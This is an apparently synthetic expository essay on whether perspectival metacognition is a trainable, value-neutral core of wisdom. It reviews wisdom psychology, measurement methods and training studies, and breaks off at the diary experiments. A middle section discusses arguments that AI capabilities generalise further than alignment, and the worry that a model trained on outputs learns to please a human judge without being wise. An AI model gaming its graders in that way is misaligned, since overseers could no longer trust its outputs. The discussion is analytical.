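# Perspectival metacognition as a trainable, value-neutral core of wisdom

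## What the claim says and where it comes from

Perspectival metacognition is psychologists' term for a small group of thinking skills: noticing the limits of one's own knowledge, recognising that a situation is uncertain, finding out how it looks to other people, and adapting one's approach to it. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when someone rereads a paragraph because they did not understand it, or checks a sum. The perspectival kind involves managing several points of view on one situation, including one's own. Many psychologists who study wisdom now regard these skills as the thinking part of wisdom, and some have proposed building them into artificial intelligence (AI).

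Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. She could trust her own judgement, which is usually excellent. Instead she admits that she is out of her depth and consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the colleague's knowledge less relevant, decides that nothing does, and adopts the colleague's view. Most people would call this wise, although it required no additional knowledge of cardiology.

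One can draw three claims from work of this kind. The first is that these skills are the core of wisdom, so explaining them explains most of wisdom. The second is that feedback can train them, much as it trains a chess player or a weather forecaster. The third is that they are value-neutral, meaning that they serve any ends equally well without changing them. An agent's ends are the things it wants for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Johnson and colleagues describe a second character, Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what might have caused the loss. The exercise is useful, and it would work just as well for a candidate with terrible aims.

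### From sages to processes of judgement

In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of the psychology of wisdom, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a shift in focus from wise people, who were pictured as rare and usually old, to the processes that support sound judgement under uncertainty. Three models mark stages in this shift.

The Berlin Wisdom Model, developed by Paul Baltes and his team, treats wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct of life. Researchers using the model ask people to think aloud about problems such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home at once, and look for answers that allow for context, differing values and uncertainty. Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory defines wisdom as using knowledge and skill for the common good, by balancing one's own interests, other people's and society's over the short and long term. Igor Grossmann studies wise reasoning by looking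 at how people think through a particular social difficulty, and whether they show intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and does not know), consider other people's perspectives, integrate them, and recognise uncertainty and change.

On Grossmann's account, the same person can reason wisely one day and fail to the next. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, report that wise reasoning varies dramatically across cultures and regions, and they object to studying it as a fixed property of a person. In the 2026 revision of their article, Johnson and colleagues likewise reject the idea of a wise elite, saying that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. The claim that wisdom can be trained depends heavily on this view. If only a few sages were wise, there would be little for anyone else to practise, but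 people who sometimes reason wisely might learn to do so more often. Variation from one situation to the next shows that wise reasoning can change, but not that teaching can change it or that the change would last.

### The Common Wisdom Model

By the late 2010s, wisdom researchers had too many models and often meant different things by the same word. A group of them met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle their disputes by discussion, guided by a survey of scientists who study wisdom and related subjects. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), by Grossmann and nine co-authors, presents the result, which they called the Common Wisdom Model. It describes wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". The University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, presented the model as a foundation for studying wisdom in AI, medicine and other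 fields.

A survey and a meeting are good evidence of what experts mean by a word, but weaker evidence of what makes people wise, because the experts could agree and still be wrong. Their agreement is still some evidence, since the group included people with different views of wisdom. Monika Ardelt, one of the ten authors, has her own model, in which sympathy and compassion make up one of three dimensions of wisdom. According to a note in the paper, the group's members also differed in minor ways over the moral part.

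*A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) names the model's two components perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. In Johnson and colleagues' summary, the metacognitive component includes considering context, taking multiple perspectives, accounting for short- and long-term effects, thinking reflectively, and being aware of the limits of one's knowledge. The moral component includes balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth, and an orientation toward the common good. *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020), a commentary published alongside the model, describes both as the model's foundational psychological components.

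The claim that perspectival metacognition is the core of wisdom keeps the first component of the Common Wisdom Model and drops the second, a reduction that Grossmann and colleagues did not propose in their 2020 paper. Johnson and colleagues come closer. The glossary to their 2026 article defines wisdom as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems (those that do not yield to analysis or calculation) and sets no moral condition, and they would rather give AI the right strategies than the "right" values. But they write in the same article that metacognition does not exhaust wisdom and that most models also treat concern for others as central. They doubt that experience alone would train these skills in a machine. Johnson and colleagues therefore lend some support to each of the three claims but do not assert all three together, and nobody else seems to either.

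Johnson and colleagues offer one argument that would make the reduction easier to defend. Where people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or where third parties care about their reputation, putting the common good first may be the most effective policy even for someone who is purely self-interested. If so, a skilled reasoner would often behave as if she had moral aspirations, whether or not she had any. The argument is sound for dealings that will be repeated or that can affect the agent's reputation, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to be decent to a stranger whom the agent will never meet again and whose complaints nobody would believe.

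The line between the components is also less clear than the two headings suggest. The 2020 model puts balancing interests under the moral heading. By 2026, Johnson and colleagues count "viewpoint balancing", which means recognising differing interests and combining them in one decision, among the metacognitive skills. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the balance of interests its own heading, separate from perspectival metacognition. The pursuit of truth is officially a moral aspiration, yet a person who did not care about the truth at all would have little use for knowing the limits of her knowledge. Anyone who wants to keep only the thinking part of wisdom therefore has to decide where that part ends, and the decision affects whether the result looks value-neutral.

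### What reality corrects

One reason to separate the two components comes from outside psychology, in an argument about why advanced AI might be hard to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. The argument can be useful even to people who don't share that expectation.

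The argument is that some questions have something like a single answer: what the world is like, how to find that out, and which actions bring about which results. A person with a wrong belief about one of these makes wrong predictions, and then, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". If an engineer wrongly believes that a bridge will carry a lorry, the bridge will fail when a lorry crosses it. Bad methods of forming beliefs are exposed in the same way, because they keep producing bad predictions. In machine learning the correction is automatic. The training procedure measures each error and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it, and over many errors the model acquires a better way of predicting.

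Failed predictions don't correct an agent's goals the way they correct its beliefs. An agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants to own every stamp in the world can hold the same true beliefs and make equally good predictions. Each can reflect on its goal at length and find nothing wrong with it by its own standards. Yudkowsky says the choice of a goal has "unbounded degrees of freedom", meaning that there is no limit to the number of goals an agent could consistently have.

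His main evidence is the human species. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single standard, the number of surviving descendants (more exactly, copies of their genes). It produced brains that could eventually get people to the Moon, but it didn't make people want as many descendants as possible.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, a post from the same year, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares draws the related conclusion that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended, and to generalise is to carry over to situations unlike those of training. Soares compares good thinking to a well with sloping sides. Wherever a learner starts, training rolls it towards the same bottom, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as counting different heaps of apples teaches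 the same arithmetic. But this leaves open what the agent is trying to achieve, and no comparable well draws its goals towards anything in particular. He also predicts that AI systems will at some point become able to work far outside their training, and that the good behaviour their makers trained into them will not carry over.

The prediction is much more contentious than the asymmetry it starts from. Human evolution is only one case, and a reader commenting on Soares's post called it an imperfect analogy. The reader argued that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI systems learn a model of the world and a set of rewards separately, then use both to plan. The reader thought this difference should help alignment carry over, but not by enough. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and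 traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the systems.

An account of wisdom doesn't need to settle that dispute. It needs only the more modest claim that facts correct beliefs and ways of forming beliefs but do not correct ends, which would hold even if Soares were wrong about everything that follows. Neither he nor Yudkowsky applies this claim to wisdom in these pieces, so the application here is an inference. If a skill such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge belongs with beliefs, the same facts will correct everyone who gets it wrong. Learners with different teachers, temperaments and ends should therefore converge on the same skill. Moral aspirations belong with ends, and nothing in the argument implies that learners would converge on those. If wisdom consisted only of the thinking skills, people could then learn it from experience,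 whether their ends were good or bad.

### Two questions for each skill

The definition that Johnson and colleagues give in 2026 suggests that some of the thinking skills may not belong with the beliefs. They distinguish perspectival metacognition from the kind that helps with well-structured tasks, such as monitoring one's memory, where there are clear criteria of accuracy. The perspectival kind is for messy social problems with values at stake, in which a person has to coordinate several partly conflicting standpoints and cannot simply mark them right or wrong. Read strictly, this definition places the skills where events are least likely to expose a mistake. Training people to be wise in general and seeing who succeeds would not solve this problem, because, as *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) points out, there is no external criterion for who is wise.

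It is best to assess each skill in the bundle separately by asking two questions. Is there an outcome that someone can check? Can a grader score an answer against that outcome without making a value judgement? If both answers are yes, the skill has a ground truth, a fact against which anyone can check an answer without first agreeing on what is good. To answer the second question, it helps to imagine two graders who know the same facts but want opposite things. If they would still have to give the same score, the scoring requires no value judgement.

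Suppose Daphne says she is 60 per cent sure her patient has a certain condition, and a test later settles the matter. Her estimate has an observable outcome and can be scored neutrally, since a rival would have to give it the same score as her best friend would. Willa, the third character in Johnson and colleagues, presents a harder case. Her children are arguing bitterly about money, and she advises them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. One can check in ten years whether they are still on speaking terms, but there is no neutral way to score the advice, because the children may disagree about whether that was worth the money. Other judgements have no observable outcome. Nobody will ever observe how Daphne's patient would have done if Daphne had ignored her colleague, because that treatment never took place.

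A learner can infer little from a single outcome, even one that can be checked. Glück and Weststrate note that when people recall their own wise moments, they nearly always tell stories that ended well, as if wisdom required success. They argue that it doesn't, because some situations have no good way out, and a person may act wisely in one and still fail. A learner therefore needs enough outcomes for luck to average out. If a doctor is 60 per cent confident in a guess and it proves right, she has learned almost nothing about whether 60 was the right number. She would learn a good deal from the recorded results of five hundred guesses made at that confidence.

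If a skill passes on both questions, feedback can in principle train it, and different learners should converge on it. The skill also meets half of the requirement for value-neutrality, because agents get the same correction whatever their goals. The other half, that using the skill doesn't change those goals, needs separate evidence. For example, someone who becomes very good at working out how things look to her neighbours may start to care about them.

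A skill that fails the test can still be taught, because a teacher can grade it by judgment, and a person or an AI model can grade it using a rubric, a written list of criteria. But the learner then learns what the grader approves of. Yudkowsky warns that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned perfectly from their grades would learn the errors too. Raters also differ in what they value, so two schools with different rubrics could teach quite different skills and call both wisdom.

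## How metacognition is supposed to produce wise judgement

Johnson and colleagues' 2026 account begins with the intractable problems for which people need wisdom. A textbook problem, by contrast, has a correct answer and comes with the information needed to find it, so anyone good enough at statistics and arithmetic will do well. Some real tasks are like this too, and doing them well doesn't require wisdom. In the 2024 version of the article, Johnson and colleagues note that squirrels, goldfish and bees handle the early stages of vision almost as well as an ideal statistician would.

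### What makes a problem intractable

Sometimes it is unclear what would count as a good result. Two values are incommensurable when no common scale measures both, as with money and affection in the quarrel between Willa's children. In BBC Science Focus' *The one surprising habit shared by the world's best decision-makers*, Grossmann makes a similar point about choosing a partner, where no one can use probability theory to work out how much kindness is worth how much humour. A choice is transformative when making it may change what the chooser wants. Someone who was indifferent to children may care about little else after having one, and it is hard to say whether they should have based the choice on their old preferences or their new ones.

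In other cases the goal is clear, but the chances of different outcomes are hard to judge. Under radical uncertainty, a person cannot list the possible outcomes or can only assign them probabilities arbitrarily. Ron is in this position when he plans a campaign. A chaotic process, such as the weather, depends so heavily on its exact starting point that nobody can predict it far ahead. A nonstationary process changes while people are learning about it, so older data mislead them. An out-of-distribution situation, like the symptoms that puzzle Daphne, lies far outside the reasoner's experience. Finally, some problems, such as chess, are computationally explosive, which means that a best answer exists but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has.

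All of these problems are hard to solve in advance, but some are easy to check afterwards. Nobody could have properly calculated the chances of Ron's candidate, yet everyone learns on election night who won. A chess player who can't compute the best move still finds out whether she lost. Willa has no comparable way to find out whether her advice was right. A transformative choice is even harder to judge afterwards, because the person looking back no longer has the preferences of the person who made it. With a nonstationary process, the results arrive, but the lesson may be out of date by the next case. "Intractable" therefore covers problems with and without a ground truth, and calling a problem intractable doesn't settle whether anyone can learn from the results.

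### Strategies, and strategies for managing them

On this account, people deal with intractable problems at two levels. An object-level strategy produces a possible answer. Many of these strategies are heuristics, or rules of thumb that use only a few facts, such as "prioritize family relationships", which Willa may have followed. Another is narrative thinking, in which a person builds a causal story from what she knows and the cases she remembers, as Ron does when he works out how his candidate might lose. Johnson and colleagues also include formal procedures, which they call decision technologies. Daphne might use one to score a patient's risk with an algorithm.

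When a crude rule beats a careful analysis, the usual explanation is overfitting. A forecaster who fits a complicated formula to past elections will also fit accidents that won't recur. A rule that relies on one or two strong signals is less exposed to this error. How often the crude rule wins is uncertain. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues wrote that heuristics "often outperform" analytic optimisation, but by 2026 they had changed "often" to "sometimes" and added a reference to work that questions the preference for simple models.

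The main trouble with object-level strategies is that people have so many of them. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but following one means ignoring the other. People therefore also need ways to manage their strategies, and Johnson and colleagues describe three control processes for this. Input seeking means getting the facts required to use a strategy, as when Ron checks whether he knows enough about the voters to imagine a realistic defeat. Conflict resolution means choosing between conflicting strategies. Outcome monitoring means checking that the answer isn't absurd. For example, Willa normally advises compromise, but she would think again if she found one of her children taking advantage of the other.

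Six metacognitive strategies contribute to this work. Three mainly concern knowledge: intellectual humility, scenario flexibility (considering the different ways events could unfold) and context adaptability (seeing which features make a situation like or unlike others). The other three involve other people: epistemic deference (a willingness to accept someone else's expertise), perspective seeking (drawing on several points of view) and viewpoint balancing. The strategies do not match the three control processes one-to-one. The paper gives examples in which perspective seeking helps with getting inputs, context adaptability with resolving conflicts and viewpoint balancing with monitoring outcomes, but it adds that the strategies often work together.

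Perspective seeking also differs from perspective-taking, although the article's summary uses the second term. Someone who asks her neighbour what he thinks gets the answer from him, whereas someone who tries to imagine it may be quite wrong and never find out.

In their review of wisdom research, Grossmann and Weststrate describe the same two levels with more attention to culture. The candidate strategies come from what they call folk theories, which are a culture's proverbs, stories, admired people and standards of judgement. Perspectival metacognition regulates which strategies a person uses and when. Including standards is a problem for anyone who expects all learners to converge. A person needs some idea of what choosing well is in order to choose well between two proverbs. If her culture supplies that idea too, people from different cultures could be equally skilled at managing their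 strategies and still aim for different results.

### Daphne's decision, step by step

Daphne, a cardiologist, starts with a rule that has served her well: trust her own judgement. A cardiologist who second-guessed every decision would struggle to do the job. Then she notices that she can't explain her patient's symptoms. Johnson and colleagues classify this recognition as intellectual humility, and it stops her from applying her usual strategies to a case that they don't fit.

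She now needs another strategy, so she tries perspective seeking and consults the junior colleague who knows the patient's history. The colleague gives her new information, but now the rule "trust your judgement" conflicts with the rule "trust more knowledgeable experts". Neither rule is better in general, because Daphne is the more knowledgeable expert with most patients.

Daphne uses context adaptability to settle the conflict by asking whether anything about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant than it appears. If he had last seen the patient before a major operation, for instance, much of what he knew might be out of date. She finds nothing like this, concludes that he is probably right, and adopts his view, a step called epistemic deference.

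Every step in this sequence depends on a question of fact, such as whether Daphne understands the symptoms or whether her colleague's diagnosis is correct. Viewpoint balancing plays no part, because nobody's interests conflict. It would be needed if the patient wanted to refuse a treatment that his family wanted him to have. The paper's most detailed example therefore shows the skills where they are easiest to check, and it offers little support for the idea that the same skills work when values conflict.

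The example also raises a doubt about the boundary between the two levels. "Trust more knowledgeable experts" is an object-level strategy, and the 2026 article puts deferring to one's elders at the same level. Yet epistemic deference, the willingness to defer in these ways, is a metacognitive strategy. One could reply that the rule proposes an answer while the skill governs whether to accept it, but then something has to govern the skill, since it is possible to defer too much. If Daphne had been more humble, she might have asked for help with every patient and treated very few of them. The model lists what she should consider but not how much weight to give each consideration. She could learn the weights from experience if she recorded when she and her colleagues disagreed and who turned out to be right.

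It is also uncertain whether Daphne consults anyone because she is aware of her ignorance. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues used her case to explain a disagreement about introspection. On the classical view, she consciously recognises that she doesn't know enough, this recognition causes her to seek another opinion, and she can accurately report that it did. On the other view, which co-author Nick Chater has defended in a book, the mind is "flat" and has no hidden reasons for introspection to find. Daphne would then observe herself consulting a colleague and infer that she must have been unsure.

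The authors don't choose between these views. Metacognition would still be useful if the second were true, they suggest, because putting a reason into words can constrain what a person does later, even if the reason was invented. After explaining herself once, Daphne may be quicker to ask next time. But the second view would weaken any study that measures wisdom by asking people to describe how they reasoned, because their descriptions could be plausible stories about decisions they reached in some other way.

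### Two kinds of metacognition

In 2024 and 2025 the claim was about metacognition in general. It was narrowed only in 2026 to perspectival metacognition, excluding the kind that suits well-structured tasks. A student uses the well-structured kind when she predicts which words on a list she will remember tomorrow, and a test the next day will show how accurate her predictions were. Researchers have well-developed methods for studying such judgements. According to Johnson and colleagues, these methods work even with some animals and can separate how well someone performs a task from how well she judges her own performance.

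Perspectival metacognition draws on perspectivism, a family of philosophical views holding that people always understand a situation from some standpoint. The reasoner compares interpretations to reach "a state of maximal situational clarity" rather than a single correct answer.

The article treats perspectival metacognition as central to wisdom and as the weak link in present AI, but also describes it as the hardest kind of metacognition to check. It contains no test for situational clarity. A father can feel clear about a family quarrel and have misread everyone in it. The article recognises part of this problem. It says that existing tests of whether a system's confidence is accurate are much more tractable than tests of perspectival skill would be, but miss the richness of everyday problems. The danger is that researchers will improve what they can measure and assume that the rest has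 improved too.

The problem is less severe than the definition suggests, because the definition doesn't fit all the skills the authors put under it. For example, they count recognising the limits of one's knowledge "when decisions affect others" as perspectival metacognition. Daphne's decision affects her patient a great deal, but the diagnosis is not a matter of standpoint. A judgement can be social, important and messy and still have a right answer. Of the six skills, intellectual humility seems most similar to the student's predictions about her memory, and viewpoint balancing least similar.

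### From an alternative to alignment to a supplement

Johnson and colleagues have also changed what they expect these skills to do for AI safety. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they presented wise AI as "an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values", and in the text they added that alignment might not be a feasible or even a desirable engineering goal. They gave three reasons. People disagree, even within one society. Norms also differ between cultures, and the concentration of leading AI companies in the United States makes this problem worse. Finally, today's norms may be mistaken, and building mistaken norms into machines could hold back moral progress. They thought giving AI the right metacognitive strategies might be cleaner and more practical.

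Johnson and colleagues dropped this offer from the abstract of the version they submitted to the journal in May 2025. They now wrote that engineering wise social interaction, "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment", might be necessary to achieve alignment's goals. They keep that wording in the 2026 article and also concede that there is more to wisdom than metacognition. They still see serious objections to picking one set of values, but they have become less confident that metacognition could replace values.

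The more cautious position is easier to defend, as an example in all three versions shows. An AI might be biased toward inaction, so that it would not take an action that risked harm according to any one of several human norms. Metacognition would help it learn the norms and avoid overconfidence about them. But someone would still have to decide which norms to include and what counted as harm, and an AI could understand a norm perfectly without caring whether it broke it.

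This is a problem for anyone who claims both that the skills are value-neutral and that they could replace alignment. Skills that serve any ends equally well will also serve bad ones, so something else has to make the ends good. If the skills can replace good values, they are not neutral. The 2026 wording is compatible with either possibility, but not with both.

### Inherited or learned

In 2026, Johnson and colleagues also added a conjecture about where the two levels come from. They suspect that metacognitive abilities are mainly evolutionary adaptations, built into the human brain because they are useful in every context. They think object-level strategies vary too much between situations to be built in, so people mostly acquire them through experience, upbringing and teaching. They acknowledge that development, culture and self-reflection affect metacognition and that biological evolution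 has shaped some object-level strategies, and they call the division a starting point.

They think the conjecture suggests that a machine may need different kinds of training for the two levels. An AI system could pick up heuristics from experience and from others, as people do, but experience alone would probably not give it metacognition. Training normally rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so the model might learn to please a human judge by imitating a wise person's decisions without being wise. They therefore consider rewarding the choice of strategy as well as the answer. They also suggest that no amount of training might be enough for current models, just as no amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk. In that case, engineers would have to change the architecture.

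The reason they give for the conjecture is weak, because writing is useful in almost every context of modern life, yet everyone who can write had to learn it. They also cite a rival account as a qualification of their own. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) agree that metacognition is adaptive and that other animals have some of it, but they warn against assuming that every human form of it is genetic. They argue that people depend on others to learn how to notice, interpret and communicate the subtle cues that show whether their thinking is going well, such as a feeling of confidence. They propose that cultural evolution, not genetic evolution, has made human metacognition fit for purpose.

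If metacognition is culturally learned, people have been teaching it for as long as it has existed in its present form, and the prospects for teaching more of it look better. The earlier finding that wise reasoning varies greatly between cultures fits this account well, but it doesn't refute the view that metacognition is inherited, because people could inherit the same ability and use it to different extents.

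Even if the conjecture is true, it gives only limited support to doubts about training on outputs. Natural selection acted only on results, so if metacognition evolved, selection on results was enough to produce it. But selection had far more time and could rebuild the brain, whereas ordinary training adjusts the connections within a fixed design. The comparison with evolution is therefore a better argument for changing the architecture than for grading the reasoning. The separate worry about pleasing the judge applies most strongly where a person's approval decides the score. It is weaker where the score depends on something like a patient's test results, which don't change with how impressive the diagnosis sounds.

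A wise machine might not reason as a wise person does, however it is trained. People use metacognition largely to save effort, because their memory and attention are limited. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues suggested that a machine with far more computing power might generate vast numbers of scenarios before acting, where a person would stop after three or four. But computing costs money too, and rules of thumb help any reasoner who lacks information. Johnson and colleagues leave the question open, but it limits how much convergence one should expect. Two learners corrected by the same facts could agree about how likely a candidate is to lose and still reasonably differ about how long to spend thinking about it.

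### Copying the wise

Grossmann and Johnson apply the two-level account to people in *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (2025). People have traditionally tried to become wise by imitating wise people or adopting good habits and rules of thumb. Grossmann and Johnson accept that these methods help in some situations, but argue that they often fail with ill-defined problems and transformative decisions, and recommend cultivating metacognition instead. On the two-level model, imitation might fail because a student who watches Daphne can copy what she does but can't see how she decided to do it. He may conclude that good doctors ask their junior colleagues, and then ask one who has never met the patient.

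This advice doesn't contradict the conjecture that metacognition is mostly inherited, since people can improve an inherited ability with practice, as runners do. The advice does rely on Grossmann and Johnson's broad definition of metacognition as the ability to reflect on and regulate one's thoughts, goals and emotions. If regulating a goal means dropping a plan that isn't working, the skill can still be value-neutral, because it doesn't require judging the plan's purpose. But if it includes asking whether an ambition was worth having, some people who practise it will end up wanting different things, so a defender of value-neutrality would have to leave such questioning out of the definition.

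Grossmann and Johnson also say that metacognition is not a cure-all. *A Dual Process Theory Perspective on the Role of Radical Uncertainty*, a commentary on their article by a decision scientist at the business school INSEAD, helps to explain why. It separates four sources of good decisions: the accuracy of the strategies a person starts with, her ability to detect errors, her knowledge of better rules, and her ability to apply them. Metacognition as Johnson and colleagues describe it contributes most obviously to detecting errors. It also helps a person to find and apply a better rule, but it can't guarantee that one is available. Daphne's humility would have helped her patient much less if nobody in the hospital had known his history.

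## What studies of people measure, and whether training works

Psychologists who study wise reasoning, their name for perspectival metacognition as they measure it in people, cannot directly observe Daphne realising that she is out of her depth. They rely instead on what people write or report about a difficulty in their lives, usually a quarrel. In their two main methods, either raters score a written reflection or people fill in a questionnaire about their own thinking.

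### Scoring what people write

Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, illustrate wise reasoning with a letter to an advice columnist. A woman complains that around election time her husband shows political news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object, and that he refuses to stop. On their account, she might reason wisely by first admitting that she may not know why he does it. She might also consider that he has behaved differently before and may do so again, think about how the evening looks to the friends, and look for an arrangement that suits both them and him. Wise reasoning in this sense doesn't lead to any particular solution.

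*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) explains how raters score such a reflection. A participant recalls a recent conflict, reconstructs where and when it happened, thinks about it for at least 30 seconds, and writes at least a paragraph. Two raters then look for five themes: intellectual humility, recognition of change, other people's perspectives, the search for a compromise, and the search for a resolution. Each theme scores 1 if the writer never mentions it, 2 for one passing mention, 3 for several, 4 for one in-depth discussion, and 5 for two or more such discussions. If the woman wrote only that her husband might calm down after the election, she would get a 2 for recognising change and a 1 for each of the other themes.

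The raters agreed closely, with agreement above 0.84 for every theme in one experiment and above 0.79 in another, where 1 is perfect. But they were agreeing about whether a theme appears, and a theme can appear in a paragraph that is quite mistaken. If the woman explained at length that her friends secretly enjoy the clips, she could get a 4 for considering their perspectives even if they dread every visit. The scoring is fairly neutral, since two raters with opposite politics could give her the same score, but it doesn't measure how accurately she reads her friends, because nobody checks what she wrote against an outcome.

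Most people also mention very little. In the first experiment, scores of 3 and 5 each made up less than 1.3 per cent of the total, and the rest clustered near the bottom of the scale. A higher score therefore usually means that someone mentioned a theme they would otherwise have left out, or said more about it.

### Asking people about their own thinking

The questionnaire is the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza, Grossmann and others published in 2018. People recall a conflict and rate how much they used each of 21 ways of thinking about it. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the scale's five facets: considering the other person's perspective, considering change and the different ways the situation may unfold, intellectual humility, searching for a compromise, and viewing the event as an outsider would. One humility item is "Carefully examine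 whether one's view of the situation may be wrong".

Cheng and colleagues also report that Brienza's team found the scale's internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, to be above 0.90. Alpha is high when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, but it also rises with the number of items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 21 items reach 0.90 with an average correlation of only 0.30. The items are correlated enough for their average to be useful, but they could still be measuring several loosely related things.

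The correlation between people's scores on two occasions two years apart is about 0.48. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would be expected to score about half a standard deviation above average the second time. Grossmann and colleagues found the same correlation for their raters' scores between laboratory visits about six weeks apart. The correlations may be moderate because the measure contains a lot of error, or because people really reason differently about different quarrels, as Grossmann's theory predicts. The second explanation is plausible, but because the theory predicts that scores will vary, it is harder to notice if the measure is unreliable.

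The scale's correlations with other measures of wisdom run from 0.19 to 0.39, so it shares only about 4 to 15 per cent of its variation with them. Tests of the same trait should agree much more closely. Researchers may be measuring different parts of something complex, or some of the tests may not measure wisdom at all. Intelligence explains little of the variation in scores, since Grossmann and Brienza report only weak positive relations between wise reasoning and standard intelligence tests.

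Questionnaires about humility are also unreliable because people who lack humility may not know it. Some researchers also change the question. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked how useful each strategy would be in the conflict, but a person can sincerely rate a strategy as very useful without ever having used it.

Both methods also measure some of what the Common Wisdom Model calls moral aspirations. The questionnaire has an item about trying "to find a solution that works for both sides", and raters give credit for seeking compromise. In a footnote, Grossmann and colleagues connect the search for conflict resolution with moral aspirations. A tenant who understood her landlord perfectly and used this understanding to get everything she wanted would score poorly on these themes. So when a study finds that high scorers do well in life, their thinking skills may not be the only reason.

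### One skill or several

*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against the assumption that wise reasoning is a single ability, and against two related assumptions. If wise reasoning were a single ability, training any part of it would train the whole. The study followed 499 North American adults for a year. In several waves, participants recalled bad experiences and rated their use of four features of wisdom: intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective-taking, and the search for a compromise.

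Treating the four features as a single ability assumes that they have a hidden common cause, as an infection can cause both a fever and a cough. In a network model, the features affect one another directly. Admitting that she might be wrong could lead someone to ask what her sister thinks, and the answer could suggest a compromise. Smith and colleagues found that a network model fitted their data better than models with a common cause, and concluded that wisdom consists of distinct but related features. The better fit is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the mind works this way, because quite different causes can produce similar correlations.

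They also tested whether people show these features consistently across situations. Both the use of the features and their perceived relevance varied from one situation to another and were less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. This agrees with Grossmann and Brienza, who report that wise reasoning varies at least as much within one person over several days as between people's averages. Grossmann, Smith and colleagues point out in *Wisdom in time*, a review of dynamic models of wisdom, that such variation makes a single test a poor guide to how someone usually reasons.

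The remaining assumption is that differences between people follow the same pattern as changes within one person. This is often false. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but anyone who types faster than usual will make more mistakes. Smith and colleagues found that the two patterns also differed for wisdom. So even if humble people are usually good at considering other perspectives, we cannot infer that making someone humbler will make her consider more perspectives. That requires direct evidence from a training programme.

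These findings count against treating perspectival metacognition as one trainable thing, but they don't rule out a core made of several parts. They also rest on participants' self-reports, and scores from raters or performance tests might show more unity or less.

One of the study's results does give some hope that training could work. People who reported more self-distancing than usual (looking at their own situation as an outsider might), together with more distress, also reported more of the four features three months later. Social support and how people appraised the event did not show this pattern. The study was observational, so something else may have caused both the distancing and the later wisdom, but experimenters had already been trying to produce the effect deliberately.

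### Solomon's paradox

"Trained" can mean that a person scores higher on a measure of wise reasoning, reasons better in situations her training didn't cover, or makes better decisions. A study can support the first of these claims without supporting the other two.

Much of the work on training began with Solomon's paradox, the finding that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. It is named after the biblical king, who gave excellent judgements to others but managed his own life badly. In a 2014 study, Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Both younger and older adults reasoned less wisely about their own case. When the researchers had people think about their own case from a distance, the difference disappeared.

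*The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) summarises earlier experiments on distancing by Kross and Grossmann. Participants reasoned about career prospects in a recession, or about what would happen if their preferred candidate lost the 2008 American presidential election. Those who took a distanced view showed more intellectual humility, and more readiness to accept that circumstances change, than those who immersed themselves in the problem. The experiments show that an instruction can change how someone reasons in the next few minutes, so people probably already have some of the skill and fail to use it. But none of the participants practised the skill, and the effect may not last without the prompt.

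Later tests of the paradox have found a fairly small effect. Xu and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to recall a troubled relationship, either their own or a friend's. On a five-point scale, participants rated wise-reasoning strategies as more useful for a friend's conflict (3.73 on average) than for their own (3.50), a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap appeared in all five facets. Two earlier studies by Huynh and colleagues, with 356 participants, had found only a marginal overall difference, and only intellectual humility gave a consistent result.

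The paradox may also depend on culture. Cheng and colleagues compared 230 Chinese and 239 American participants and found that the advantage in reasoning about other people's conflicts seemed larger among the Americans, though they describe this cautiously. They had expected this difference because people in China may see a close friend's trouble as more like their own. However, the Americans were also about 14 years older on average, which the analysis adjusted for, and the researchers recruited them through a different website. If the cultural explanation is right, distancing exercises developed in North America might work less well, or differently, where people see close friends as less separate from themselves.

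All these later studies measured how useful people *thought* the strategies were. They found that people undervalue wise strategies in their own quarrels, but they didn't measure what people did.

### Keeping a diary in the third person

The best test of training in this literature is a pair of diary experiments by Grossmann and colleagues. They tested whether people who practised distancing every day would reason more wisely about a new conflict when nobody told them to distance themselves.

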